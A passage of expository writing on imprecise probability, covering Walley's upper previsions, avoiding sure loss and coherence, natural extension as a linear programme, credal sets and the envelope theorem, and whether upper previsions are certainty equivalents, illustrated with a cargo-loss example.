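With finitely many states, a linear prevision is an ordinary expectation. Any loss X is a sum of losses that each occur in one state, so its price is the sum of X's value in each state multiplied by the price of losing 1 unit in that state. These unit prices are never negative, and they add up to 1 because exactly one state is true, so they are probabilities. If an owner settles on 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three states of the cargo, her upper and lower previsions are both 27. De Cooman and colleagues explain that the correspondence still holds with infinitely many states if we require probabilities to add up only for finitely many events at a time. In this precise case, the probabilities of events determine every other price.

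This is de Finetti's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, it in effect assumes that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. The owner with a single price of 27 would pay 25 to hand the loss over and would take it on for 30. The owner with only the three judgements has not committed herself to either trade. Quaeghebeur and colleagues allow for this lack of commitment by treating accepting a loss and accepting its opposite as separate statements. Someone who makes both is indifferent, but a person may also make neither.

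The lower and upper previsions can be equal for some losses and differ for others. In Walley's example of the two coin tosses, losing 1 unit if a given toss lands heads has a single price of 1/2. Losing 1 unit if both land heads has a lower prevision of 0 and an upper prevision of 1/2. But losing 1 unit for each head has a single price of 1, however the tosses are related. Its lower prevision is at least 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 by superadditivity, and its upper prevision is at most 1 by subadditivity. Since the lower prevision cannot exceed the upper, both equal 1.

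Naming a single price for each loss on a short list does not guarantee that the prices are linear. Miranda gives an example with five states and four functions, which we can read as losses:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| X3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a person prices each of the four losses at 0. If she only takes on losses at that price, no combination makes her lose in every state, and the same holds if she only hands them over. But if she hands over X1 and X2 and takes on X3 and X4, she loses exactly 1 unit in every state. No D that satisfies the four conditions can produce these prices, because it would have to contain a sure loss.

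## When do the numbers fit together, and which probabilities lie behind them?

People usually start with a few prices, like Miranda's four, rather than a set D, and then have to check that the prices fit together.

Let K be the collection of losses that a person has priced. K can contain any losses, and it may contain very few. For each loss X in K, she has stated an upper prevision P̄(X). Lower previsions can also be included, because conjugacy turns them into upper previsions. For example, if X is the cargo loss, its lower prevision of 15 becomes an upper prevision of −15 for −X.

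### Avoiding sure loss

If she takes on a loss Xi for P̄(Xi), her gain is P̄(Xi) − Xi, which depends on the state. Her prices avoid sure loss if, for every finite selection of losses X1, …, Xn from K and all multiples λ1, …, λn ≥ 0,

sup { λ1[P̄(X1) − X1] + … + λn[P̄(Xn) − Xn] } ≥ 0.

The expression in braces is her total gain when an opponent makes her take on λ1 copies of X1, λ2 copies of X2 and so on. The supremum is over all states. If the supremum equals −δ for some positive δ, she loses at least δ in every state, or slightly less if each trade takes place just above the stated price.

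An owner with upper probabilities of 0.4 for no damage, 0.3 for minor damage and 0.2 for severe damage fails this test. She would accept 0.9 in total to take on a loss of 1 unit in each of the three states, and since one of them is certain to occur, she would lose 0.1 whatever happens. When someone has priced only the separate states, Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, gives a quick check for any finite number of them. The upper probabilities must add up to at least 1, and the lower probabilities to at most 1.

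Because the inequality allows a supremum of exactly 0, a person can pass the test and still accept trades from which she may lose and can never gain, as with the loss (0, 0, 1) on the boundary of D. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2017) study such cases in *Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions*. They call them weak Dutch books, after "Dutch book", the usual term for a set of bets that is sure to lose.

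The test is also too lenient for trades that go ahead only if some event occurs. Suppose the owner would pay up to 0.6 for a contract worth 1 unit if there is severe damage, and up to 0.5 for a contract worth 1 unit if there isn't, with both purchases cancelled unless the ship meets a storm. In a storm she loses 0.1, because she pays 1.1 for contracts that together return exactly 1, but she avoids sure loss because she loses nothing if there is no storm. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig use the same two numbers in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments* to argue for a stricter test, avoiding uniform loss, which considers only states where at least one of the trades goes ahead. They also suggest mechanical ways to correct the prices. Here the owner could lower both by 0.05, or cut both by one eleventh.

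### Coherence

Suppose someone asks 40 for the cargo's loss, X = (0, 30, 90), and 88 for a second loss, Z = (60, 60, 90). These prices avoid sure loss, because she gains on both trades if there is no damage. But Z is never greater than 60 + X/3, which is (60, 70, 90). She would take on a third of X for 13⅓, and she would bear a certain loss of 60 for 60. So her price for X already commits her to taking on Z for 73⅓:

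| | No damage | Minor damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of X − 40 | −13⅓ | −3⅓ | 16⅔ |
| Z − 73⅓ | −13⅓ | −13⅓ | 16⅔ |

The second row is at least as good as the first in every state. Her stated price of 88 is therefore 14⅔ too high.

Coherence rules out prices like this. It requires that, for all losses X0, X1, …, Xn in K and all multiples λ0, λ1, …, λn ≥ 0,

sup { λ1[P̄(X1) − X1] + … + λn[P̄(Xn) − Xn] − λ0[P̄(X0) − X0] } ≥ 0.

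With λ0 = 0, this is the condition for avoiding sure loss. To see what the last term adds, let λ0 = 1 and suppose that the supremum is −δ. Then in every state

X0 − (P̄(X0) − δ) ≤ λ1[X1 − P̄(X1)] + … + λn[Xn − P̄(Xn)].

The right-hand side is her net loss from trades at her stated prices. The left-hand side is her net loss if she takes on X0 for δ less than she asked, and it never exceeds the right-hand side. Her other prices therefore commit her to a lower price for X0 than she stated. In the example, X0 is Z, X1 is X and λ1 is 1/3, and the expression in braces equals −14⅔, −24⅔ and −14⅔ in the three states.

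Nobody can use her price of 88 to make a certain profit from her, but it can lead her to choose badly. If someone offers her 80 to take on Z, she may decline because 80 is below her price. Yet she would accept 13⅓ to take on a third of X, which leaves her at least 6⅔ worse off in every state than taking on Z for 80.

Only one term in the inequality has a minus sign. Pelessoni and Vicig point out that this is the only difference from de Finetti's condition, which allows any number of them. Miranda's four prices satisfy Walley's condition but violate de Finetti's because the losing combination reverses two trades at once, which requires two minus signs.

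### Three axioms

The definition is easier to check when K is a linear space, meaning that it contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each of them, including negative multiples. Fröhlich and Williamson give three axioms that are then equivalent to coherence:

1. P̄(X) ≤ sup X.
2. P̄(λX) = λP̄(X) for every positive λ.
3. P̄(X + Y) ≤ P̄(X) + P̄(Y).

Prices derived from D always have these properties. To get them from the coherence inequality instead, we only have to choose the right losses. If X0 = X is the only loss, the inequality becomes sup X − P̄(X) ≥ 0, which is the first axiom. If X0 = X + Y, with X and Y as the other two losses and every multiple equal to 1, the losses cancel and leave

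P̄(X) + P̄(Y) − P̄(X + Y) ≥ 0.

For the second axiom, we set one copy of λX against λ copies of X, and then exchange their roles.

In the other direction, suppose the three axioms hold, and write S for λ1X1 + … + λnXn. By the third axiom and then the second,

λ0P̄(X0) ≤ P̄(λ0X0 − S) + λ1P̄(X1) + … + λnP̄(Xn).

By the first axiom, P̄(λ0X0 − S) is at most sup(λ0X0 − S). Substituting this and rearranging gives exactly the coherence inequality.

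When the list of prices is short, the prices can satisfy the axioms and still conflict. Neither 40 nor 88 exceeds the worst loss of 90, and Z is not a multiple of X, so the two prices satisfy all three axioms as far as the axioms apply. Detecting the conflict requires the full definition.

### Natural extension as a linear programme

Finding the 73⅓ above took a lucky comparison between Z and X. A computer can find such prices systematically. For the cargo, the problem is to

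minimise α

subject to X − α ≤ λ1·G1 + λ2·G2 + λ3·G3 in every state, with λ1, λ2, λ3 ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, a search for the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Here each state supplies one constraint:

- No damage: −α ≤ λ1/2 − λ2
- Minor damage: 30 − α ≤ −λ1/2 + λ2 − λ3
- Severe damage: 90 − α ≤ −λ1/2 + λ3

The smallest possible α is 40, with λ1 = 0, λ2 = 40 and λ3 = 50. These are the 40 copies of G2 and 50 copies of G3 that made a payment of 40 sufficient.

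The multiples also show how sensitive the price is to each judgement. Suppose the owner is a little less sure that minor damage is at least as probable as severe damage and accepts G3 only with an extra payment of 0.01. She needs that payment for each of the 50 copies, so the price of the cargo rises by 0.5.

If the person has stated prices rather than judgements, we replace each G with her net loss from a trade at a stated price, Xi − P̄(Xi). The smallest α is then the natural extension of her prices to X, which can differ from the price she stated for X. Walley and colleagues note that a list of prices is coherent exactly when natural extension reproduces every price on it. In the example, natural extension reproduces the price of 40 for X but lowers the price for Z from 88 to 73⅓.

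Natural extension can repair incoherent prices only if they avoid sure loss. If some combination of trades loses at least 1 unit in every state, adding more copies of it to the right-hand side lets α fall without limit. The person would then be committed to paying any sum, however large, to take on any loss.

Walley and colleagues trace the problem to George Boole, who asked in 1854 how to tell whether given probabilities are consistent and what they imply about other events. Their main example is a tournament of three matches between three football teams, where someone gives a precise probability to each of the 27 possible combinations of results. The probability that a particular team wins the tournament can still be anywhere from 0.325 to 0.53, because some combinations end in ties on points that goals must settle. Adding rough probabilities for the five undecided combinations narrows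 the range to between 0.3955 and 0.4945, although for one of them the person says only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

### Where the probabilities come from

No probabilities appear in the linear programme for the cargo. They enter as weights on its three constraints.

α is at least the expected loss from the cargo under any probabilities p1, p2 and p3 for the three states that give each of G1, G2 and G3 an expectation of at most 0. To show this, we multiply each constraint by the probability of its state and add the results. The left-hand side becomes the expected loss minus α, because the probabilities sum to 1. The right-hand side becomes a sum of non-negative multiples of the three expectations, so it is at most 0.

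Every sufficient payment is therefore at least as large as every expected loss calculated in this way. The best lower limit on the payment comes from a second linear programme, called the dual:

maximise 30·p2 + 90·p3

subject to p1 ≤ 1/2, p1 ≥ p2 and p2 ≥ p3, with p1, p2, p3 ≥ 0 and p1 + p2 + p3 = 1.

The first three constraints express the owner's three judgements by requiring G1, G2 and G3 to have expectations of at most 0. By a standard theorem, if either programme has a finite best value, the other has the same one. So the smallest sufficient payment equals the largest expected loss that the judgements allow.

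The set of all probabilities that satisfy the constraints is the owner's credal set. Each set of three probabilities is a point in a plane, because the third is fixed by the other two, and the credal set is a triangle in that plane. To find its corners, we turn two of the three judgements into equalities at a time. For example, p1 = 1/2 and p1 = p2 give (1/2, 1/2, 0). An expectation is linear in the probabilities, so its largest and smallest values over the triangle always occur at corners:

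| Corner | Cargo X | Minor damage only (0, 30, 0) | Severe damage only (0, 0, 90) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 15 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 40 | 10 | 30 | 70 |

The largest number in each column is an upper prevision and the smallest is a lower prevision. The cargo's interval is again 15 to 40. The middle corner does not affect that interval, but it gives the lower prevision of 7.5 for minor damage alone.

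The owner's price for Z is 70, although the price of 40 for X by itself implied only 73⅓, because a single price carries less information than the judgements behind it. Probabilities of 5/9, 0 and 4/9 also give the cargo an expected loss of 40, and Z one of 73⅓, but they make severe damage more probable than minor damage, which the owner's judgements exclude.

### The envelope theorem

The link between prices and probabilities is general. For any collection K:

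- The prices avoid sure loss if and only if there is at least one linear prevision Q with Q(X) ≤ P̄(X) for every X in K.
- The prices are coherent if and only if, in addition, each P̄(X) is the largest value of Q(X) among the linear previsions that satisfy this condition.

The second statement is the envelope theorem. Its linear previsions form the credal set, which is empty when the prices incur a sure loss.

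Miranda gives a three-state example in which lower probabilities avoid sure loss but are incoherent. Someone sets lower probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the single states and 0.6 for each pair. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 satisfy these limits, so there is no sure loss. But the limits on the pairs cap the second and third states at 0.4 each, which leaves at least 0.2 for the first state. No distribution in the credal set gives the first state a probability as low as the stated 0.1, so the numbers are incoherent. Natural extension raises the 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

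One half of the envelope theorem is easy to prove. If we calculate prices by taking the largest expectation in some set of probabilities, the prices satisfy the three axioms. No expectation exceeds the worst possible loss, and multiplying a loss by λ multiplies every expectation by λ. The largest expectation of X + Y is at most the sum of the largest expectations of X and Y, because a single probability may not maximise both.

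For the other half, we assume that P̄ is coherent on all losses. We need a linear prevision Q that never exceeds P̄ and agrees with it at a chosen loss X. We first set Q(X) = P̄(X), which also fixes Q for all multiples of X. For negative multiples, Q does not exceed P̄ because the lower prevision of X never exceeds the upper.

Then we price one further loss Y at a time. Any loss V that already has a price puts a ceiling of P̄(V + Y) − Q(V) on Q(Y), and any loss W that already has a price puts a floor of Q(W) − P̄(W − Y) under it. There is always room between them, because

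Q(V) + Q(W) = Q(V + W) ≤ P̄(V + W) ≤ P̄(V + Y) + P̄(W − Y).

The last step is subadditivity. With three states, Q is complete after at most three losses. With infinitely many states, the process never ends, so the proof relies on the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that a complete Q exists. If the person has priced only some losses, natural extension first supplies coherent prices for the rest.

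As in de Finetti's theory, the probabilities behind Q need to add up only for finitely many events at a time. Suppose someone will pick a positive whole number, and for each number a person would agree, without payment, to lose 1 unit if that number is picked. If an opponent gives her any finite number of these losses, she loses nothing when a different number is picked. She therefore avoids sure loss, even though she gives each number a probability of 0 and gives a probability of 1 to some number being picked. She would be certain to lose 1 unit if she took on all the losses together, but the definitions consider only finite combinations.

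### What the credal set represents

Each coherent upper prevision defined on all losses corresponds to exactly one closed convex credal set. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set includes its boundary. Adding mixtures to a set does not change the prices, because the expectation under a mixture lies between the expectations under the probabilities mixed.

Walley illustrates this with the two coin tosses that may depend on each other. One person knows that the second result either always matches the first or is always the opposite, so she considers only two probability distributions. Another knows nothing about how the tosses are related and also considers every mixture of those two. Both people set the same prices for everything, so a credal set derived from prices cannot show which probabilities someone thinks possible.

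In Miranda's urn example, the set can be read as a list of candidates for one true probability, because the urn of ten balls has a definite composition that Jack does not know. Walley rejects this as a general interpretation. He argues that in most problems there is no true probability, and that the theory does not need one, because the behaviour of someone setting prices is enough to justify all the rules. The triangle summarises the commitments the cargo owner makes in her three judgements, and she can make them without believing that the voyage has an exact probability of severe damage.

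The two interpretations give the same prices here, but Walley notes that the prices can differ when the owner adds a judgement of independence, because the interpretations define independence differently. For Walley, two events are independent if learning about one would change neither the upper nor the lower probability of the other. Someone searching for a true probability would instead require the events to be independent under every candidate probability.

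### What the probabilities of events leave out

The owner's upper and lower probabilities for events did not determine her price for G2 because they do not determine her credal set. Her set has three corners, but the set of all distributions consistent with those probabilities has five. The two extra corners are (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), under which G2 has a positive expected loss, and (5/12, 1/4, 1/3), under which severe damage is more probable than minor damage.

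The price of the cargo happens to stay the same, because the new corners give expected losses of 30 and 37.5, which are inside the interval from 15 to 40. Other prices do change. For a loss of (0, 90, 60), which might arise if insurance covers part of any severe damage, the upper prevision is 50 under her three judgements and 55 under the event probabilities alone.

The missing information also affects her probabilities and price after she learns something new. Suppose a message reports that the damage is not severe. Under the three judgements, the probability of no damage is then between 1/2 and 2/3. Under the event probabilities alone, it is between 2/5 and 2/3, as Walley calculates for the football match. The owner's price for taking on the cargo after the message would be 15 in the first case and 18 in the second.

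The event probabilities can determine the whole credal set before an update but not after it. In the example of the two tosses, they determine it until someone reports that at least one toss landed heads. Under every probability in the updated set, "only the first" and "only the second" are equally probable, so an even bet between them has a single price of 0. If we keep only the updated event probabilities, we lose that equality, and the upper prevision of the same bet rises to 1/2.

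We also cannot always rebuild prices from event probabilities with a simple formula, the best-known candidate being the Choquet integral. For a loss of 1 unit per head, it adds the upper probability of at least one head, which is 1, to the upper probability of two heads, which is 1/2. This gives 3/2, but the only coherent price for this loss is 1. The two upper probabilities cannot hold together, because at least one head is certain only if the results are always opposite, and then two heads are impossible. Walley shows that the formula is reliable only for upper and lower probabilities that satisfy a further condition, which these do not.

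### Is coherence the right standard?

In Walley's procedure, the prices or judgements a person supplies only have to avoid sure loss, which he calls "a much weaker requirement" than coherence. Natural extension then makes the results coherent. Requiring people to state coherent prices themselves looks too strong, because someone who asks 88 for Z has only failed to notice what follows from another price, and with dozens of prices nobody could notice everything that follows without a computer.

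This answer assumes that she will accept the correction. If she insists that 88 is the least she would take, she must reject one of the conditions on D. The obvious ones to question are scaling and addition, which depend on a linear scale.

Pelessoni and Vicig discuss a weaker standard, centred convexity, which keeps the coherence inequality but requires λ1 + … + λn to equal λ0 and the price of a zero loss to be 0. A person may then ask more than ten times as much for ten shares in the cargo as for one. But giving up proportional pricing is not enough to let her keep her price of 88. One third of X is a mixture of X and a zero loss, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, so the argument for 73⅓ still applies.

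Walley presents coherence as a norm and does not expect it to describe how people actually reason. He suggests that weaker conditions, such as avoiding sure loss, may describe that better.

Coherence is too weak to be a complete account of rationality because it only requires a person's prices to be consistent with one another, not with her evidence. An owner with records of thousands of similar voyages can ignore them, set prices of 0 and 90 for the cargo, and still be coherent. An owner who is certain of severe damage for no reason is also coherent. Miranda distinguishes internal rationality, which coherence covers, from external rationality, which concerns whether the prices fit the evidence.

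A coherent person can also learn in perverse ways. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes someone about to watch two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. She gives a probability of, say, 0.01 to two heads, 0.01 to two tails, and 0.49 to each of the mixed results. Before the first toss, she gives heads on the second a probability of 0.5. After seeing the first toss land heads, she lowers it to 0.02. Coherence allows this, although a head is normally some evidence that the coin favours heads.

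According to Miranda, Walley holds that coherence is necessary for rationality but may not be sufficient. Further requirements could include principles of symmetry and independence, or a rule for matching one's probabilities to known chances. Bradley proposes that a rational person's probabilities should also let her learn from evidence and should not depend on irrelevant features of how someone describes the problem.

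The additions are hard to satisfy with precise probabilities. In a puzzle that Bradley takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. If we treat lengths below and above 1 metre alike, the probability that a box is no more than 1 metre wide is 1/2. But the area of a face can be up to 4 square metres, and if we treat each of those square metres alike, the probability is 1/4. An interval of probabilities can include both answers.

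But a wide enough interval can make learning impossible. Someone with vacuous prices for every sequence of coin tosses treats all descriptions of the outcomes alike, and is still completely ignorant about the next toss after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Bradley argues that a large class of imprecise probabilities avoids this problem. The vacuous prevision has it even though it is coherent.

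## Is the upper prevision a certainty equivalent in the ordinary sense?

When Fröhlich and Williamson introduce the upper prevision, they write that "this is the certainty equivalent for X". If the term has its ordinary meaning, the owner must find the uncertain loss on the cargo exactly as bad as a certain loss of 40, just as the traveller found the risk of a dent exactly as bad as a certain loss of €32.

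### Willing in one direction only

Wheeler calls a person indifferent between two options if she regards each as at least as good as the other. If she regards neither as at least as good as the other, the options are incomparable for her. So if the owner is indifferent between the cargo's loss and a certain loss of 40, she must be willing to exchange either for the other, which means accepting both X − 40 and 40 − X.

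She accepts X − 40. But 40 − X is (40, 10, −50), which costs her something unless the damage is severe, and her judgements allow severe damage a probability of 0. By translation equivariance and conjugacy,

P̄(40 − X) = 40 + P̄(−X) = 40 − P̲(X) = 40 − 15 = 25.

Someone would have to pay her another 25 units before her judgements committed her to swapping the cargo's loss for a certain loss of 40. The same calculation works for any loss:

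P̄(P̄(X) − X) = P̄(X) − P̲(X).

The extra payment always equals the difference between the two prices, so the upper prevision is a point of indifference only when those prices are equal.

For certain losses between 15 and 40, the owner's judgements do not commit her to an exchange in either direction. This is different from indifference. If she were indifferent between the cargo's loss and a certain loss of 30, she would prefer a certain loss of 29 to the cargo's. But her judgements do not commit her to that preference, because 29 is also between 15 and 40. She may also have no preference between the cargo's loss and a certain loss of either 20 or 35, although she prefers losing 20 to losing 35.

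The upper prevision is thus the point at which the decision maker becomes willing to take on X in place of a certain loss. Fröhlich and Williamson's explanation covers only this direction, since they say that she will take on X if she receives the payment. The explanation is correct, but the term "certainty equivalent" suggests that she would also accept the certain loss in place of X.

### Two cases in which the term is exact

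An owner who settles on probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a linear prevision, with a single price of 27 for X, so X − 27 and 27 − X both have an upper prevision of 0. If she accepts losses on the boundary of D, she accepts both, and 27 is her certainty equivalent in the ordinary sense. Wheeler notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who arrived at the betting argument independently of de Finetti, stated it in terms of indifference between an uncertain reward and a certain one.

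A person can be indifferent between an uncertain loss and a certain one even if her prices for other losses are imprecise. In the example of the two coin tosses that may depend on each other, a person who accepts boundary losses is indifferent between losing 1 unit for each head and a certain loss of 1, even though she has no single price for losing 1 unit if both tosses land heads.

The other case is a person who ranks losses by their upper previsions, so that X is at least as good as Y whenever P̄(X) ≤ P̄(Y). A certain loss of 40 and the uncertain loss on the cargo both have an upper prevision of 40, so they tie. This person can compare any two losses, because any two numbers can be compared. *Decision-making under risk* (2023) derives a ranking of this kind from six axioms about preferences between rewards. A reward's value is its lowest expectation over a set of probabilities, and a constant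 reward of c has the value c. For losses, the corresponding number is the highest expected loss, which is the upper prevision.

### What the ranking adds to Walley's theory

Walley's conditions on D do not imply this ranking. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, identify what has to be added. Their decision maker has two preference relations. The first contains the preferences she can convince others are right, and it may be incomplete. The second contains the choices she will actually make, so it must be complete. It only has to be defensible, meaning that nobody can convince her it is wrong.

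On a linear scale, X is at least as good as Y in the incomplete relation if X's expected loss is no greater than Y's under every probability in the credal set. This condition is equivalent to P̄(X − Y) ≤ 0, so the incomplete relation matches Walley's theory with the boundary of D included.

Two principles connect the incomplete relation to the complete one. Under Consistency, every preference in the incomplete relation also belongs to the complete one. Under Default to Certainty, the complete relation ranks a certain loss as strictly better than an uncertain one unless the incomplete relation ranks the uncertain one as at least as good.

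For the cargo, Consistency implies that the owner finds X at least as good as any certain loss of 40 or more. Default to Certainty implies that she strictly prefers any certain loss below 40 to X. If her preferences are continuous, she also finds a certain loss of 40 at least as good as X, because she strictly prefers losses of 39.9, 39.99 and so on to X. She is therefore indifferent between X and a certain loss of 40. By the same argument, she is indifferent between any loss and a certain loss equal to its upper prevision, so by transitivity she ranks all losses by their upper previsions.

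Under Walley's theory, the owner's judgements commit her to bearing a certain loss in place of X only up to 15. With Default to Certainty added, she would bear 39, as she would under Maaß's rule for comparing total positions. Gilboa and colleagues also study a weaker principle, Caution, under which the certain loss only has to be at least as good, and they describe even this as "a much more demanding assumption" than Consistency. They acknowledge that many people find worst-case evaluation unreasonable.

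Without Caution, the owner can also complete her preferences by using the highest expected loss over a smaller set of probabilities inside her credal set, or the expected loss under a single member of it. For example, the cargo's certainty equivalent is 30 if she uses only (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and 15 if she uses only (1/2, 1/2, 0). Consistency alone allows any certainty equivalent from 15 to 40, of which 40 is the most cautious.

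Ranking losses by their upper previsions also gives up a property of Walley's preferences. In his theory, adding the same loss Z to both sides of a comparison cannot change it, because (X + Z) − (Y + Z) = X − Y, but it can change the complete ranking by upper previsions. Suppose the owner uses this ranking and someone offers to replace the cargo's loss X with a certain loss of 30. She agrees, since 30 is less than X's upper prevision of 40. If she also holds a policy that pays out exactly X, however, keeping the cargo's loss leaves her with a loss of 0 in every state, whereas the exchange leaves her with 30 − X, which has an upper prevision of 15, so she refuses.

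Gilboa and colleagues regard this kind of reversal as reasonable. In their example, a person knows nothing about which of two states is true and has no preference between a reward of 1 in the first state and the same reward in the second. Half of each reward gives her 1/2 for certain, while two halves of the same reward leave her as uncertain as before. She can therefore treat the two rewards as equally good and still prefer the mixture. But the reversal means that 40 is the cargo's certainty equivalent only for an owner whose other holdings do not depend on what happens to the ship.

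### Certainty equivalents from expected utility

To calculate an ordinary certainty equivalent such as the traveller's €32, let φ(x) measure how bad a loss of x is, with larger losses always worse. The certainty equivalent of X is the number c for which

φ(c) = E[φ(X)].

*Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2017) gives the equivalent definition for rewards. If φ is a straight line, c equals the expected loss. If each further unit lost hurts more than the last, c is at least the expected loss, and the person is risk averse.

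In general, c is not the payment for which she would take X on. Suppose she has 200 units of wealth and values it by its logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed, and consider an even chance of losing 0 or 100. If she bears the loss, her wealth is 200 or 100, which is as good to her as √(200 × 100) ≈ 141.4 for certain. Her certainty equivalent is therefore a loss of 58.6. To take the loss on for a payment α and end up no worse off than before, she needs

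(200 + α)(100 + α) = 200²,

which gives α ≈ 56.2. The payment makes her slightly richer, so the risk bothers her slightly less. The upper prevision never separates these two numbers, because of translation equivariance.

Exponential utility is the one curved form that does not separate them either. With φ(x) = exp(θx), the certainty equivalent is

C(X) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θX)],

where θ is a positive number that measures risk aversion. Adding a constant to X multiplies the expectation by a constant factor, and the logarithm turns this back into adding the same constant. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the same formula for payments to a forecaster. They cite a result that, among strictly risk-averse people who maximise expected utility, only those with exponential utility rank lotteries in the same way after someone adds a fixed sum to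 every outcome.

Liu and Saona point out that the value of θ depends on the unit of money. A person with θ = 0.01 when she counts in euros has θ = 1 when she counts in hundreds of euros, although her preferences are the same.

With θ = 0.01, an even chance of losing 0 or 100 gives

C(X) = 100 × log((1 + e)/2) ≈ 62.0.

To find the counterpart of the lower prevision, we apply conjugacy and treat handing over the loss as taking on −X:

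−C(−X) = −100 × log((1 + 1/e)/2) ≈ 38.0.

Her two prices are 62.0 and 38.0, although she is certain that the probability is exactly 1/2. If she had no other stake in the coin, she would pay up to 38.0 for a contract that returns X. If she already bore the loss, she would pay up to 62.0 to be rid of it, because she finds a certain loss of 62.0 equally bad. Exponential utility thus produces the difference between starting positions that Maaß described, without any imprecision in the probability.

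The effect grows with θ. At θ = 0.1, the prices are 93.1 and 6.9, and they approach 100 and 0 as θ increases. For this loss, someone who knows the probability and is extremely risk averse has almost the same prices as someone who knows nothing about the coin.

### Why only the straight line fits

Suppose the same person faces an even chance of losing 0 or 200. Positive homogeneity would require her price to double from 62.0 to 124.0, but the formula gives 143.4. Her prices also violate subadditivity, because taking on the loss of 100 twice on the same toss costs more than 62.0 + 62.0. If the two losses depended on independent tosses, her price for the pair would be the sum, 124.0.

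Choosing another utility function does not solve this problem. Bäuerle and Rieder report that a certainty equivalent is translation equivariant essentially only if the utility function is linear or exponential, and positively homogeneous only if it is a logarithm or a power function. Power functions include the linear function. Because logarithms are defined only for positive amounts, the homogeneity result applies most naturally to total wealth. The translation result is enough here, since it leaves only linear and exponential functions, and the exponential has already failed the doubling test. A linear function gives the expected loss, which is a linear prevision.

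*Coherent measurement of factor risks* reaches the same conclusion about expected utility before it is converted back into money. The only coherent expected utility is the plain expectation.

Risk aversion and imprecision can also occur together. Laeven and Stadje (2011), in *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk*, consider a person who has a set of probabilities, takes the expectation of φ under the worst of them and converts the result back into a certain loss. They prove, under technical conditions, that adding a constant to the loss always adds the same constant to this certainty equivalent only if φ is linear or exponential. The linear case is the upper prevision of someone who ranks losses by their worst-case expectation. The exponential case satisfies only a weaker, convex version of coherence.

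If we apply the exponential version to the cargo with θ = 0.01 and the owner's credal set, equal probabilities again give the highest price for taking on the loss, now 47.2 instead of 40. The price for handing it over falls from 15 to 13.9. The gap between the two prices is 33.3 units, compared with 25 on a linear scale. An insurer who saw only these prices could not tell how much of the gap came from what the owner does not know about the voyage.

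We can therefore read a gap between the upper and lower previsions as a sign of imprecision only if the scale is linear, as Walley's is. Miranda and Zaffalon drop that scale in their nonlinear theory and accept that uncertainty and value then cannot, in general, be separated.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

Finance also has a broader family of certainty equivalents. An optimized certainty equivalent treats part of an uncertain loss as a bill to pay in advance. If the person pays m now, a loss of X − m remains, and a convex function ℓ converts it into a cost that is never less than the remaining loss itself. She then chooses the m that makes the total as small as possible:

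ρ(X) = inf over m of { m + E[ℓ(X − m)] }.

With ℓ(x) = (exp(θx) − 1)/θ, the best m is C(X), and the expected value of ℓ(X − m) is then 0. The exponential certainty equivalent therefore also belongs to this family. So does Expected Shortfall, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

In *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) characterise the family with three axioms. Under Strong Risk Aversion, making a loss more variable without changing its expectation never lowers its price. Under Normalization, the price of a certain loss is its amount. The new axiom, Fair-Coin Compensation, concerns two institutions that use the same risk measure and toss a fair coin to decide which of them takes a loss X and which takes Y. Before the toss, they may agree that whoever gets X will pay a fixed sum to whoever gets Y. With the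 best choice of this sum, the price of each institution's position must equal the average of the prices of X and Y.

Suppose X is 0 and Y is a certain loss of 100. Without a side payment, each institution faces an even chance of losing 0 or 100, which has a certainty equivalent of 62.0 under the exponential formula with θ = 0.01. If the institution with the zero loss pays the other 50, both lose 50, the average of 0 and 100.

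The axiom is more demanding when Y is uncertain. Blier-Wong and colleagues let Y be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and compare Expected Shortfall over the worst half of cases with Expected Shortfall over the worst quarter. Each measure has a side payment that removes the whole extra cost of the coin toss, but the two payments differ. No payment removes the whole cost under the average of the two measures. That average is still a coherent upper prevision, since averaging preserves all three of Walley's axioms. Coherent upper previsions therefore need not be optimized certainty equivalents.

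Blier-Wong and colleagues also identify where the two families overlap. If the price must never fall when the loss rises in some states, and must grow in proportion to the stake, the only optimized certainty equivalents that qualify are weighted averages of the expectation and Expected Shortfall, including the worst possible loss as a limiting case. Under ordinary expected utility, only the expectation qualifies.

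Walley's upper prevision is not a certainty equivalent in the ordinary sense. The uncertain loss on the cargo and a certain loss of 40 both have an upper prevision of 40, but the cargo's owner is not indifferent between them. Normalization has been said to make ρ(X) a certainty equivalent, because ρ(ρ(X)) = ρ(X) and so the institution is indifferent between X and a certain loss of ρ(X). That inference assumes that the institution ranks losses by ρ. A regulator can impose such a ranking on a bank, but Walley's theory does not impose one on the owner.

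The 2026 axioms also start from known probabilities. Strong Risk Aversion implies that two losses with the same distribution have the same price, whatever the evidence behind the distribution. Consider an owner who is sure of probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the cargo and uses Expected Shortfall over the worst half of cases. Her price for taking it on is

(0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 90)/0.5 = 54,

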